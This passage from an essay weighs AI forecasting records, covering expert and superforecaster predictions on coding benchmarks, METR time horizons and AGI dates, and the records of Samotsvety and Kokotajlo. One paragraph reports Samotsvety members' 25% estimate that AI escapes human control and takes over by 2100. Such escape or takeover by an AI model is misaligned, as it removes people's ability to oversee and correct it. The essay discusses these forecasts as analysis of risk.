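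In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that recent results suggest "the median expert is substantially underestimating" progress.

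A reader pointed out that the 33% was five problems out of fifteen. The four leading models before it had solved one problem each, three different problems in total. If we treat the problems as equally hard, a model with a true ability of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the more models that try, the likelier it is that one does so by chance. But the institute also based its comment on the errors from 2022, which were in the same direction.

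The panel also forecast METR's time horizons in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question used the horizon at 80% success instead of the usual 50%, and the longest on that measure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours, so most of the increase they expected by the end of the year had happened before the survey closed.

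Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That is close to the trend in METR's 50% horizon since 2019 and much slower than the trend since 2024. The horizon the panel forecast needn't grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon, but the panel's medians look like a continuation of the trend since 2019. Most of the growth the panel expected for the year happened in under three weeks.

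The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that the same people made nine months apart of how important AI will be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale of technologies on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and farming at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

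The superforecasters also now give the earlier date for AGI. The question in the 2026 survey was when most panelists would agree that AI could outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). In 2022 the superforecasters had forecast advanced AI for 2060 and the experts for 2046, but the institute used another definition and asked different experts, so the comparison shows only that superforecasters no longer clearly expect advanced AI later than experts do.

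These questions about what the panel will agree on can mislead. After the institute published *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that one question had asked panelists to predict how the panel would describe AI progress, but the report had treated the answers as the panelists' own probabilities. The blogger titotal published a full account of the mistake, and the institute corrected its report. The AGI question is also about the panel's future opinion, so the forecasts include a guess about how readily experts will admit that AGI has arrived.

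### Samotsvety and "What 2026 Looks Like"

Few forecasters from the rationalist community have a scored record on AI comparable to these. Samotsvety, which includes Sempere, has the strongest general record. It won forecasting competitions by wide margins, and a reader of the persuasion tournament's announcement noted that it had performed strongly in both yearly contests Alexander had run by then.

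Thirteen of its members gave a 25% chance that AI will escape human control and take over by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. The two questions differ, since an AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, but probably not by enough to explain a twelvefold gap. The same reader noticed that Metaculus, which had also done well in Alexander's contests, had a higher forecast of AI risk than the average superforecaster. Its forecast for an AI catastrophe was about 4%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

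Some people with excellent records on general questions take AI risk more seriously than the superforecasters do. A reader warned that the sample was tiny and that the forecasters who had stood out to Alexander might share a community and its opinions. Alexander's contests covered the coming year, so they tested Samotsvety on the same kind of short-range question that the superforecasters are good at, and neither group's record shows how well it can forecast 2100.

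Kokotajlo's record starts with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about each year from 2022 to 2026 that he posted on LessWrong in August 2021. He reasoned from how language models worked and what companies would do with them. For 2022 he imagined chatbots that were fun to talk to but erratic, and ChatGPT arrived that November. For 2025 he expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game that requires negotiation. Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022, so Kokotajlo, though known for short timelines, was about three years late on this point. The *AI 2027* scenario has so far been wrong in the other direction, predicting faster measurable progress in 2025 than there was.

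A grader can mark each claim in the 2021 story right or wrong, but can't easily compare it with the tournament. The story is mostly a single line of events without probabilities, so it can't be scored in bits. Some of its claims were also likely to come true anyway. How much credit it deserves for predicting chatbots depends on how many other people expected them in 2021, and nobody asked a comparison group at the time.

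People also choose which records to look at after seeing how they turned out. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) follows the changing dates of Kokotajlo, Lifland and others whom its creator credits with great track records. Choosing forecasters this way is sensible for deciding whose opinion to read, but it gives little evidence of how often people who reason like them are right. Kokotajlo wrote his story for a workshop run by AI Impacts, and the stories other people wrote there about the future of AI are much less well known. The persuasion tournament avoided this problem by enrolling everyone before the questions resolved.
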